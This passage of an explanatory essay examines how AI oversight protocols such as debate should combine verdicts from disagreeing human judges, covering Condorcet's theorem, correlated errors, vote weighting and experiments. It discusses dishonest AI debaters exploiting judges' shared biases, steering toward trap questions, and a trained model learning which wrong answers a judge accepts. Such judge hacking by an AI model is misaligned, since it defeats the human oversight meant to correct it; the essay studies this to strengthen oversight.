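# What oversight protocols should do when the human judges disagree

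## What oversight protocols ask of human judges, and why the judges split

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgment. People score or compare a model's outputs, and training then makes the model produce more of what they rated highly. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) find that human judgment enters at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing AI systems and supervising them as they work. Developers rely on people because nobody can write down a formula for most of what people want. A chess program can learn from wins and losses, but a model that drafts contracts has no such score, so somebody has to read the draft and judge whether it is good.

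Judging an AI system's work is difficult when the system knows more than the judge. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI)'s 2025 research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Scalable oversight methods help people judge AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues call this amplified oversight in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Most of these methods end with a human verdict, and most descriptions of them refer to "the judge" in the singular. Anyone who uses several judges has to decide what to do when they disagree.

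### The protocols

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, illustrate it with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can decide by weighing the last point in dispute, without knowing every fact about both places. Each debater is rewarded only for winning, so the method depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat that as a question for experiment.

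In consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, a single AI system argues for one answer, possibly the wrong one, while the judge asks it questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested both protocols on comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI systems could read.

Recursive reward modelling trains AI assistants to help people evaluate a harder task, then repeats the process for still harder ones. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an AI system that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and a person uses that help to give feedback. The feedback is used to train a reward model, which scores the system's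 outputs to supply the reward during training.

In market making, one model, the forecaster, predicts what a judge will finally believe about a question, and a second model supplies arguments that move that belief. The forecaster does well when its prediction is close to the judge's final belief.

Any of these protocols can replace its single judge with a panel, which is several judges who rule on the same question. The panel's split is how its verdicts divide, such as 3–2, and an aggregation rule turns the votes into one decision or one training reward. Panels have been rare in practice. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) observe in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that earlier debate experiments relied on one judge per case.

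### Rewards and decisions

A verdict can serve as one of a very large number of training rewards. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) could not rule out that aligning a highly capable system would take millions to tens of millions of short human interactions, with thousands to tens of thousands of people. Even that many may not cover every case, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. In their design, the finished system can state its answer without a debate, in which case the judges influence it only through the verdicts used in training.

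A consistent bias in the judges' rewards does far more harm in training than one wrong reward among a million. If judges tend to approve answers with many citations, whatever the citations contain, training will produce a system that cites heavily. This is judge hacking, in which an AI system learns to win the judge's approval through the judge's errors rather than by being right. Developers can record a 3–2 split as a full reward, 0.6 of a reward or no reward, but their choice acts as a policy because it applies to every similar case and the system will adapt to it. Adding judges to the panel is also expensive in training, since the cost of each one is repeated across the whole run.

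A verdict can also be a single decision to accept or block something. For example, a company must decide whether to release AI-written code, or a person has to confirm an alarm after an automated filter flags an AI agent's action. UK AISI expects that costly responses to such alarms will eventually need human confirmation. A mistake in a single decision is not averaged out over later cases, and the two possible mistakes are seldom equally harmful. Blocking good code may lose a day, while accepting bad code may expose a customer database. But one decision can often wait, and a company can afford five more judges for a single important case.

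### Five judges, three to two

Suppose a company asks an AI system whether a patch, a small correction to a program, makes that program safe to release, and the system says yes. Five judges, all programmers but none a specialist in this code, read the arguments and vote 3–2 that the answer is correct. Nobody can tell from the count alone why two of them dissented.

They may simply have slipped. One dissenter misread a "less than" sign late in the afternoon, and the other lost track of which version of the code the debaters meant. These are independent errors: a mistake by one judge makes a mistake by another no more likely. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) represents the human judge as a function,

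H : X → ΔY,

where X is the set of questions, Y the set of answers, and ΔY the set of probability distributions over those answers. Put the same question to H twice and the answers may differ. If the noise is random, a protocol can see through it by asking often enough. There is plenty of noise to see through. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, object that the promise of debate relies on a nearly ideal judge, when research on the courts has found high variance even among professional judges with long training.

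The majority may instead have been misled. In this case, the AI system backed its answer with a long list of passed tests, none of which covered the dangerous part of the program. Three judges trusted the tests and approved the answer. The other two had seen this before and did not approve it. The three made a shared error, a mistake that many judges make because the same thing misleads them. If all five had made it, the panel would have been unanimous and wrong, with no split to prompt a second look.

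Carro and colleagues built their debate questions around this type of error. Someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed is more likely to accept a false claim that follows from that belief, such as that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research into such aircraft. A panel of three people with that belief and two who remember Concorde is likely to split three to two because of who was invited.

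Asking the same people again will not remove a shared error. UK AISI explains that when human judges are systematically wrong about a question, the protocol has to reach its conclusion through different questions. But trained debaters influence which questions the judges get. Judges might err on only a small fraction of ordinary questions and still err on most of the odd ones that debaters learn to steer towards. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a related worry about AI systems that do safety research. Mistakes in separate pieces of evidence may be correlated, partly because human researchers share biases, and the AI systems' errors may be harder to spot than human ones, partly because of optimisation pressure.

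A third possibility is that no judge has made a mistake. All five judges agree that the patch leaves a small, known chance of a data leak. Three would accept that risk to protect users who are exposed today, and two would not. This is a value disagreement, a split that would remain even if every judge knew all the facts, because the judges want different things. The vacation debate avoids this problem only because the judge is also the traveller. In one version of Irving and Askell's example, a debater answers the complaint that Bali is too hot by pointing out that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. If a couple with opposite tastes judged the same debate, no fact about passports or the weather would settle their disagreement.

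The word "safe" makes the seemingly technical patch question partly about values, and such words are hard to avoid. Irving and Askell doubt that anyone can cleanly separate facts from values when training a model on human answers. They also expect some disagreement to remain in reflective equilibrium, the imagined state in which people have all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, add that values vary greatly between individuals and cultures and change over time, which makes it doubtful that a larger or more careful panel would always agree.

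Finally, the judges may have answered different questions. Three took "safe to release" to mean safe from the flaw the patch was meant to fix, and two took it to mean safe from every known flaw. In the tally, this looks the same as error or a conflict of values, but the judges may agree on every fact and want the same thing, so rewording the question could end the dispute.

Irving and Askell saw a misreading of this sort in an informal debate between experts on whether two classes of computational problem, P and BPP, are probably equal. The judge, a layperson, misunderstood the question and therefore sided with the lying debater. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected an easy mistake. In a second debate, on a different topic, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge, including those who only read the transcript,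 identified the honest side. Two informal debates cannot establish that the questions made the difference. But without a way to learn how the first judge understood the question, the liar would have seemed to win simply by being more persuasive.

Real panels will often mix these causes. One of the two dissenters may be tired and the other unusually cautious about data leaks.

Whoever runs the protocol can respond to the 3–2 split in several ways. They can count the votes, equally or with more weight for some judges, and either take the majority's answer or turn the proportion into a partial reward. They can have the judges deliberate, discussing the case before a final vote. They can abstain from a verdict, so that the case gives no reward or the patch stays unreleased. They can escalate the case to more judges, better-informed judges or a further round of argument. They can also treat the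 split as information about the question, the judges or the AI system, and record it instead of reducing it to a yes or no.

### What the founding texts say about several judges

Oversight protocols give fairly little guidance on what to do when judges disagree. Irving and colleagues mention panels in a list of remedies for belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They suggest that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges may be better than a single judge, and that better judges could carry more weight. One could identify better judges by comparing individuals with the majority or by giving them independent tests, for example of open-mindedness. But comparison with the majority can penalize judges who are right, as it would the two who were right in the patch case with the misleading tests.

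Leike and colleagues deliberately leave out the question of how to aggregate different users' preferences, and limit their scope to aligning a single agent to a single user. This is a reasonable way to simplify a hard problem. But developers collect ratings from many people, and the proposal includes no guidance on what to do when those ratings conflict.

Irving and Askell went further, though they too wrote mainly about the values of one person, because they considered that case hard enough already. One of their seven research questions is whether teams of judges do better than individuals. Majority vote is the simplest form they consider, and they note that by Condorcet's jury theorem it can make weakly good judgment better or weakly bad judgment worse. Several people talking an answer through might do better, as might peer review after the fact or a structured procedure such as the Delphi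 technique, which forecasters use. They also ask whether anyone can pick out good judges without already knowing the right answers, and whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, which both matter for panels as well. Where people's values conflict, they suggest an action that is reasonable on either view, further deliberation, or inaction.

Their optimism comes partly from forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and did better still in teams, and Irving and Askell hoped that researchers might find or train "superjudges" in the same way. They recognise that the comparison is limited, because events eventually show whether a forecast was right, while debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth. Researchers can test judges on questions with known answers, but they have to hope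 that the skill transfers to questions without them.

These questions were still open six years later. In its 2025 agenda, which credits Irving and Askell as its inspiration, UK AISI asks whether alignment would improve if ratings were weighted by the raters' confidence, if several people's ratings were pooled, or if people discussed their preferences before rating. The agenda requires that the AI system's outputs have a true quality that somebody could in theory know, even if nobody can see it immediately. It therefore covers panels that disagree because some members are mistaken, but not panels that agree on the size of a risk and disagree about whether to take it.

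The questions about error were still unsettled in 2026, when Voudouris, Witte and Akata's paper on judge hacking raised four issues for designing juries in debate. Carro and colleagues list them as the calibration of judges' confidence, the diversity of the panel, deliberation, and juries that mix humans with AI systems. The same year, Voudouris and colleagues named five bottlenecks in human supervision. Four are limits of human judgment: bias and sensitivity to context, limited attention and throughput, weak reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to check the work. The fifth is "plural and contested values", which having better-informed judges would not necessarily remove.

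## Majority vote and the problem of shared errors

The simplest way to combine five verdicts is to go with the majority. In the patch case, the company would release the code on a 3–2 vote. The mathematical argument for majority voting dates from 1785, when the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet worked out the conditions under which a majority is right more often than its individual members.

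### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose n judges vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Let n be odd, so that there are no ties. Each judge is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is then

M(p) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. If p is above one half, M(p) rises with every pair of judges added and approaches 1.

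If five judges are each independently right 60% of the time, exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346, exactly four with probability 0.259, and all five with probability 0.078. The sum is the probability that the majority is right, 68.3%. With 25 such judges it rises to 84.6%, and with 101 to about 98%.

When each judge is right less than half the time, the theorem reverses and larger panels do worse. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 31.7% of the time and a majority of 25 only 15.4%. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) stress in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* that even if judges are only slightly worse than a coin flip, a large enough panel is almost always wrong.

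The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. If three programmers would accept a small risk of a data leak and two would not, there is no correct answer for the majority to have a 68.3% chance of reaching. A majority vote may still be a fair way to settle the matter, but the reason to use it is then fairness rather than accuracy. If the judges interpret "safe to release" in two different ways, the formula doesn't apply until somebody clarifies the question. The theorem also assumes that judges vote for the answer they believe is correct, which they may not do if they are trying to influence the outcome.

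According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the accuracy of very large panels still approaches certainty when judges differ in skill, provided they are better than chance on average. But adding a judge does not always help, because a weak new judge can outvote a stronger existing one. The assumption that judges' errors are independent is much harder to relax.

### What a majority vote rewards

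In training, the panel's vote becomes a reward that the AI system learns to increase. Let p now stand for the share of potential judges whom a debater's argument convinces. If a developer asks one randomly chosen judge and gives the debater a reward of 1 or 0, the expected reward is p. If the developer asks five and uses their average vote, so that a 3–2 win gives 0.6, the expected reward is still p. The extra judges make the reward less noisy but don't change the debater's incentive.

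A majority rule changes the incentive because a 3–2 vote now gets the same reward as a 5–0 vote. The expected reward is M(p), which for five judges is 10p³ − 15p⁴ + 6p⁵. Its slope, the extra reward for convincing slightly more people, is 30p²(1 − p)². One judge's vote changes the result only if the other four split 2–2, which happens with probability 6p²(1 − p)². The slope is five times this probability because any of the five judges could cast the deciding vote.

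| Share convinced | One judge, or average of five | Majority of five | Slope under majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.163 | 1.32 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.875 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.837 | 1.32 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.991 | 0.24 |

With one judge or an average, a debater's reward rises one-for-one with its share. Raising that share from 50% to 55% adds 0.05 to the reward under the average and 0.093 under the majority. Raising it from 90% to 95% still adds 0.05 under the average, but less than 0.01 under the majority. Majority rewards therefore give debaters the strongest incentive to persuade judges in close cases and little reason to wear down the last few holdouts.

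The reward from a majority vote also changes little when few judges are convinced, which is a drawback when a true answer is hard to explain. If an honest debater finds a way to convince two people in ten instead of one, its reward rises by 0.10 under the average vote but by only 0.05 under the majority vote. Training would therefore be slower to reinforce the better explanation.

As the panel grows, the reward approaches a step function, with almost no reward below half and almost full reward above it. With 101 judges, the slope at an even split is about 8. The debater then focuses on the median judge, the one in the middle when the judges are ordered from easiest to hardest to convince. Candidates in a two-party election court the median voter for the same reason.

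This happens even with five judges if the panel is fixed and the debaters have learned its habits. In the version of the patch case where two programmers distrust long lists of passed tests, a debater can gain another 0.4 under the average vote by answering their doubts. Under the majority vote, a debater that already has the other three judges gains nothing by answering those doubts, and might do better to make the list longer. Its opponent needs a third vote in addition to the two sceptics, so an objection that matters only to those two may drop out of the debate. Drawing new judges for each case makes it harder to tailor arguments to individual judges, although the debaters can still learn what the typical judge likes.

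Neither rule corrects a bias that all the votes share. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. They sampled the judge's verdict eight times for each solution and used the average as the reward, so six favourable verdicts out of eight gave a reward of 0.75. Averaging eight samples from one model reduces the randomness in its verdicts but not its systematic mistakes. When the model was trained without an opponent, its reward kept rising while the accuracy of its answers fell, because it was learning which wrong solutions the judge would accept.

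Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. But in early runs the critic learned to win almost every time by writing longer critiques, until Kenton and colleagues capped their length.

### When the same thing misleads every judge

Separate people also share errors, though less than eight samples of one model do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that votes are independent just because the voters never spoke to each other. Judges who vote in secret may still have read the same misleading evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same hot room. Judges in a debate all read the same transcript, and at least one of its authors was trying to mislead them.

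The following example shows what this does to a panel. On 80% of questions, each judge is right 70% of the time. The other 20% contain a trap, such as a list of passed tests that omits the dangerous part of the program, and there each judge is right only 20% of the time. Within each type of question the judges' remaining errors are independent. One judge is right on

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60%

of all questions, the same as in Condorcet's case above. A majority of five is right on 83.7% of the ordinary questions and 5.8% of the traps, which makes 68.1% overall.

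That is almost exactly the 68.3% of five fully independent judges. Someone who tried out a five-person panel and looked only at its accuracy would have no hint that a fifth of the questions were traps. The difference appears as the panel grows:

| Judges | Independent errors | Trap on 20% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 68.1% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 78.6% |
| 101 | about 98% | 80.0% |

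No panel of any size is more than 80% accurate. A very large panel gets almost every ordinary question right and almost every trap wrong. Its members vote about 70–30 for the right answer on ordinary questions and about 80–20 for the wrong answer on traps, so a wide margin is not evidence that the majority is right.

The theorem still doesn't help if we treat the questions that contain traps separately. The judges' errors are independent once we know that a question contains a trap, but judges are usually wrong on those questions, so a majority vote does worse than an individual judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tension. Votes become independent only when we hold fixed everything that influences several judges at once, and some of the resulting situations will be misleading.

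In Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann's version of the theorem, which allows for this, the accuracy of a very large panel approaches the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer. They also show that each added pair of judges raises accuracy, provided that a judge's chance of being right is a given amount above one half at least as often as it is the same amount below. The trap example fails this condition because that chance is sometimes 30 points below one half but never 30 points above it. The 80% ceiling still holds, by the same reasoning about large numbers, but adding judges is no longer guaranteed to improve accuracy.

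So far the share of traps has been fixed at 20%, as if questions arrived by chance, but UK AISI has warned that trained debaters may steer towards the questions that judges get wrong. Suppose they raise the share of traps to 60%. One judge is now right 40% of the time and a majority of five is right 37.0% of the time. Larger panels get closer to 40% but never exceed it, so no panel does better than a single judge. When traps make up more than about 49% of the questions, adding four judges to the first makes the verdicts less accurate.

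#### How many votes a panel is worth

Statisticians summarise this kind of dependence as an effective number of votes. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. With φ at 0 the panel keeps all k votes, with φ at 1 it has a single vote, and in between it can never exceed 1/φ however many judges join. In the trap example φ is 1/6, so five judges count as three and no panel counts as more than six. The formula measures how much averaging steadies the vote, which is not quite the same as how often the majority is right. Three independent judges at 60% would reach only 64.8%, while the five in the example reach 68.1%.

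*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. Kohli then simulated a panel whose members made the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates, but independently. That panel was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real one. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two further sets of questions the best model beat the panel.

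Agreement among the models was also weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would be. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

These were AI judges, and human panels may hold more independent information. By the same measure, Kohli estimated that the human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the questions. But the humans' own majority answer was the standard of correctness, so a mistake that most of them shared counted as correct, and the true number of effective votes could be lower.

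The correlation between judges' votes can also change as a panel works. *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) models juries whose members learn individually while the group moves towards consensus. People who judge thousands of debates together could well do the same. Each would become more accurate, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that they are right.

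### Juries as a defence against judge hacking

As Carro and colleagues summarise it, Voudouris, Witte and Akata's 2026 paper on judge hacking shows that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) calls debate-by-jury a partial remedy. It helps when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but it can amplify errors from a shared bias.

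Under the reward formula, a misleading style of argument that works on one judge in five earns 0.2 on average with a single random judge. That may be enough for training to reinforce it if the debater has nothing better to offer. The same style earns 0.058 on average under a majority vote of five judges, and less than 0.001 with 25. To do well against a large jury, a dishonest debater has to find an argument that deceives most people, which should be harder than finding one person's weak spot.

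A misleading argument that works on three judges in five earns an expected reward of 0.60 from a single judge, 0.683 from a majority of five and 0.846 from a majority of 25. The jury that reduced the reward for the first trick therefore increases it for this one. Debaters also have an incentive to improve tricks that fall between these two. Raising a trick's success rate from 20% of judges to 30% gains a debater about 0.105 under a majority of five, slightly more than it would under the average vote.

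The proposal therefore depends on having judges who make different mistakes. If the judges in the earlier example, who meet a trap on 20% of questions, each fell for different traps, independently of the others, each would still be right 60% of the time. But the 80% ceiling would disappear, and a majority vote of 101 of them would be right about 98% of the time. A panel of different ages, nationalities and professions is useful if those differences lead its members to make different mistakes. Five programmers who all trust passing tests don't provide that diversity when they judge the patch, wherever they come from.

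The proposal also requires that no false claim available to the debaters can convince more than half of the judges. Measuring how often misleading arguments succeed on average doesn't establish this, because a trained debater doesn't choose arguments at random. Even if the average misleading argument convinces only 20% of people, the debater will look for an exceptional one that convinces 60%, and can keep using it once found.

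Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider this worst-case standard crucial. They acknowledge that their own experiments, in which voting made human judges more accurate, did not test it. Their debaters argued for statements the researchers had assigned, so they could not search for the claims that would fool the most people.

One objection to juries is that the biases most useful to a dishonest debater are likely to be the common ones. A debater that meets a new judge every time can rarely exploit one person's quirks, but it can exploit a weakness that most people have in almost every case. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in a study of 369 people that changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. If each judge would otherwise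 be equally likely to pick either side, and the judges vote independently, a shift of that size in each judge's vote moves the majority verdict of five judges by nearly 16 points.

In that situation, enlarging the jury is the wrong use of resources. The developer would learn more by taking debates that trained systems have actually produced, showing each one to many judges, and counting how often more than half of them pick the wrong side. UK AISI points out that developers can always see which questions trained debaters bring to the judges by observing the debaters' behaviour. It is harder to know whether the judges answered correctly, because test questions with known answers may not include those most likely to mislead them.

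### Weighting the votes

If some judges are better than others, counting them equally wastes information. For independent judges the best possible rule gives each one a weight equal to the logarithm of the odds that they are right:

w = log(p / (1 − p)).

This follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose both answers start out equally likely. A vote from a judge who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of that judge's answer by 9, and a vote from one who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the answer with the larger total is more probable. A judge who is right 50% of the time gets no weight, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, because a vote from someone who is usually wrong is evidence for the other answer.

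Abramowitz and colleagues consider a panel of five judges who are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. Their votes are weighted 0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.85 and 2.2. The best judge outweighs the other four together, so the weighted vote always matches that judge's and is right 90% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 82% of the time.

The percentages are hard to know. Abramowitz and colleagues consider a chair who must estimate them, as a senior academic does when weighing referees' reports. The chair is right only 60% of the time and rates each panel member by how often the two of them would agree. These estimates are far too low, and the best judge no longer outweighs everyone else, yet the weighted vote is still right 89.8% of the time. Rough weights can evidently give most of the benefit of exact ones if they rank the judges correctly. A chair who is wrong more often than right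 would reverse the ranking.

A developer could get such estimates from test questions with known answers, or use the judges' own confidence, as Carro and colleagues did in their weighted votes. Both methods give each judge a single number, which is misleading when judges share errors. In the trap example, every judge is right 60% of the time overall, so all five get the same weight and the weighted vote gives the same result as a majority vote. The correct weight would be 0.85 on ordinary questions and −1.39 on traps, but a developer who could tell which questions were traps would have little need for the panel. Kohli found a similar problem with real data. Weighting the nine AI judges by accuracy, or with a standard statistical method for estimating each judge's error rates, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even when the calculation used the correct answers.

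Weights are more useful when at least one judge is unaffected by the trap. Suppose one of the five judges is replaced by a programmer who ignores the list of tests and reads the code, so she is right 70% of the time whether or not a question contains a trap. Her weight is now 0.85 and each of the others has 0.41, so her answer wins if even one colleague agrees. When traps make up 20% of the questions, the panel is right 69.6% of the time with or without weights. If the debaters then push the share of traps to 60%, the simple majority falls to 41.6% and the weighted vote, still using the old weights, falls to 55.5%, while she alone would still be right 70% of the time.

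But the company has to know which judge she is. On a test of ordinary questions she scores 70%, the same as her four colleagues, so she gets the same weight.

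## Voting and discussion among debate judges: the experiments

Carro and colleagues had people judge debates between AI systems, and had some of the judges talk to each other as well. They recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. The questions covered ten real but little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers.

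Each judge first chose between two general statements about one of these topics, one true and one false. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of judges with the true and the false belief. The judge then chose between two specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again, giving a confidence from 0 to 100 each time. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three rounds of up to 100 words each. As in the earlier example of supersonic aircraft, the false specific statement fitted the false general belief. About two-thirds of the judges' first answers about the specific statements agreed with their general belief.

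Some participants questioned a single AI consultant instead. Others read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. In the discussion condition, two to four people who had read the debate chatted online for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. The last group chatted with two AI judges that argued for opposite statements.

| Condition | Unit counted | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
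|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, single judge | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a different question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI judges | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority of three | 72 panels | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
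| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 72 panels | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Among the 92 single judges, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 switched from right to wrong. In consultancy the switches roughly cancelled out, yet the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73. After correction for the number of tests, only the single debate judges and the two kinds of voting had statistically significant gains in accuracy.

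### How much the vote added

Voting had the largest gain in the table, 19.4 points against 16.3 for single judges, but the voting panels were simulated. Carro and colleagues took people from the debate and discussion conditions who happened to have read the same debate, sorted them into groups of three, and counted their existing answers as votes.

This lets us separate the effect of the debate from the effect of the count. Three sets of participants followed the same procedure up to their second answer, which they gave after reading a debate alone. They scored 57.6%, 63.0% and 54.3% on that answer. Nobody had discussed anything yet, so the spread of almost nine points comes from who was in each sample and from luck. The sample that scored 63.0% had 77 people with the true general belief and 50 with the false one.

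After the debate, 190 of these 324 people (58.6%) were right, up from 48.5% before it. Carro and colleagues also report 61.3% for a pool of debate and discussion judges. The majority verdict was right 62.5% of the time, which is only one to four points better than a single person who has read the debate, depending on which figure is used.

If three judges are each right with probability p, Condorcet's formula gives their majority a 3p² − 2p³ chance of being right. That is 62.8% when p is 58.6%, and 66.7% when p is 61.3%. The panels were right in 45 of 72 cases, or 62.5%, which nearly matches the first figure and falls below the second, as it would if the judges shared some errors. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 74%, so it isn't clear which figure describes the panels better.

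The 19.4-point gain is larger than four points because it compares panels after the debate with panels before it. Of the 216 people in the panels, 43 switched to the right answer and 15 switched away from it, a net gain of 13 points. Majority voting accounts for the other 6.5. If the 216 went from 45.4% right to 58.3% and voted independently, panels of three would go from 43.1% to 62.4%, which is very close to the actual result. Voting lowers the starting score by 2.3 points, because when individuals are right less than half the time, a majority of them is right even less often. It raises the final score by 4.1 points. Both effects increase the measured gain, but only the second helps someone supervising an AI system.

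Confidence weighting has a similar problem. It raised the number of correct panels from 31 to 33 before the debate and from 45 to 47 after it. Two extra panels at each stage is weak evidence that the method helps, though it might still be a good one.

The experiment supports debate much more than juries. The juries' four-point advantage may well be real, since it is about what the theorem predicts, but a study would need roughly 2,000 juries and as many single judges to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A developer would also have to pay three people per verdict for that advantage.

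### Panels that share a belief

The panels' accuracy depended heavily on what most of their members believed at the start. When most began with the true general belief, the debate raised accuracy from 66.7% to 83.3%. When most began with the false one, the debate more than doubled accuracy, from 19.4% to 41.7%, but the panels still got most questions wrong.

Debate raised the accuracy of single judges with the false belief by a similar amount, from 20.0% to 44.4%. That is still below one half, and voting among judges who are right less than half the time lowers accuracy. Single judges with the true belief reached 70.2%. If a panel had two judges with the true belief and one with the false belief, and their errors were otherwise independent, it would be right 67.9% of the time. With one true believer and two false believers, it would be right 54.4% of the time. Replacing one judge changes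 the result by more than 13 points, several times what the panel gained over a single judge.

Judges' beliefs don't have to divide a panel in this way. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims about the disease. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim, citing sources, and the judge could question them. Across 448 sessions, the mainstream judges' accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% and the sceptics' from 62.0% to 69.0%.

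Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. The abstract's figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, compare debate with consultancy, in which judges hear from a single consultant. The two figures differ because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 56.0% but raised sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%.

If Rahman and colleagues' judges had voted in threes after debate, again with independent errors, a panel with two mainstream members would have been right 78.9% of the time and one with two sceptics 78.0%. After consultancy, the figures would have been 63.0% and 67.1%, so the choice of jurors would have mattered less after debate. But neither camp in Rahman and colleagues' study started out mostly wrong. Carro and colleagues wrote their questions so that the false belief pointed to the false answer, which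 is closer to what a dishonest debater would look for.

Nobody put the COVID-19 judges into panels, though, and equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that the two camps make different mistakes.

### Why discussion helped a crowd and not these judges

Of the 127 people in the discussion condition, 6 switched to the right answer after talking and 7 switched to the wrong one. The other 114 kept their votes. Their average confidence still rose from 65.8 to 71.1, so the discussion made them more confident without making them more accurate.

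Discussion can make a majority vote less accurate even when it leaves individual accuracy unchanged. The five independent judges in Condorcet's case, each right 60% of the time, reached 68.3% by majority. If they first talk until all five agree, and are still right 60% of the time on average, their unanimous verdict is also right 60% of the time, because they no longer make independent errors that the majority can outvote.

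*Debate or Vote* (2025) derives the unchanged average from a model of AI agents that read each other's answers and update by Bayes' rule. If p is an agent's belief in the correct answer after round t, then

E[p(t + 1) | everything up to round t] = p(t).

A process like this, in which the expected change is zero, is called a martingale. Discussion may leave an agent more or less convinced of the truth, depending on which peers it happens to hear, but it doesn't change the agent's belief on average. In the model, essentially all of the gain in accuracy therefore comes from majority voting. The equation doesn't account for the possibility that a good argument is easier to accept than a bad one, which is the most obvious reason to hold a discussion. *Debate or Vote* also treats a more general case in which expected beliefs shift.

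Discussion has helped people much more on other tasks. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, ran an experiment with 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. The audience wrote down estimates of quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on each of four figures. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first estimates. When people made a second estimate without discussion, the crowd's average improved by less than 3%, so extra time to think doesn't explain the result.

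This is often a reason given for letting panels deliberate, but a single group's answer was no more accurate than the average of five independent estimates. The advantage appeared only when Navajas and colleagues averaged several groups that had talked separately. Their measurements of bias and spread suggest why. If m groups give estimates with a common bias b and a variance s² between groups, the expected squared error of their average is

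b² + s²/m.

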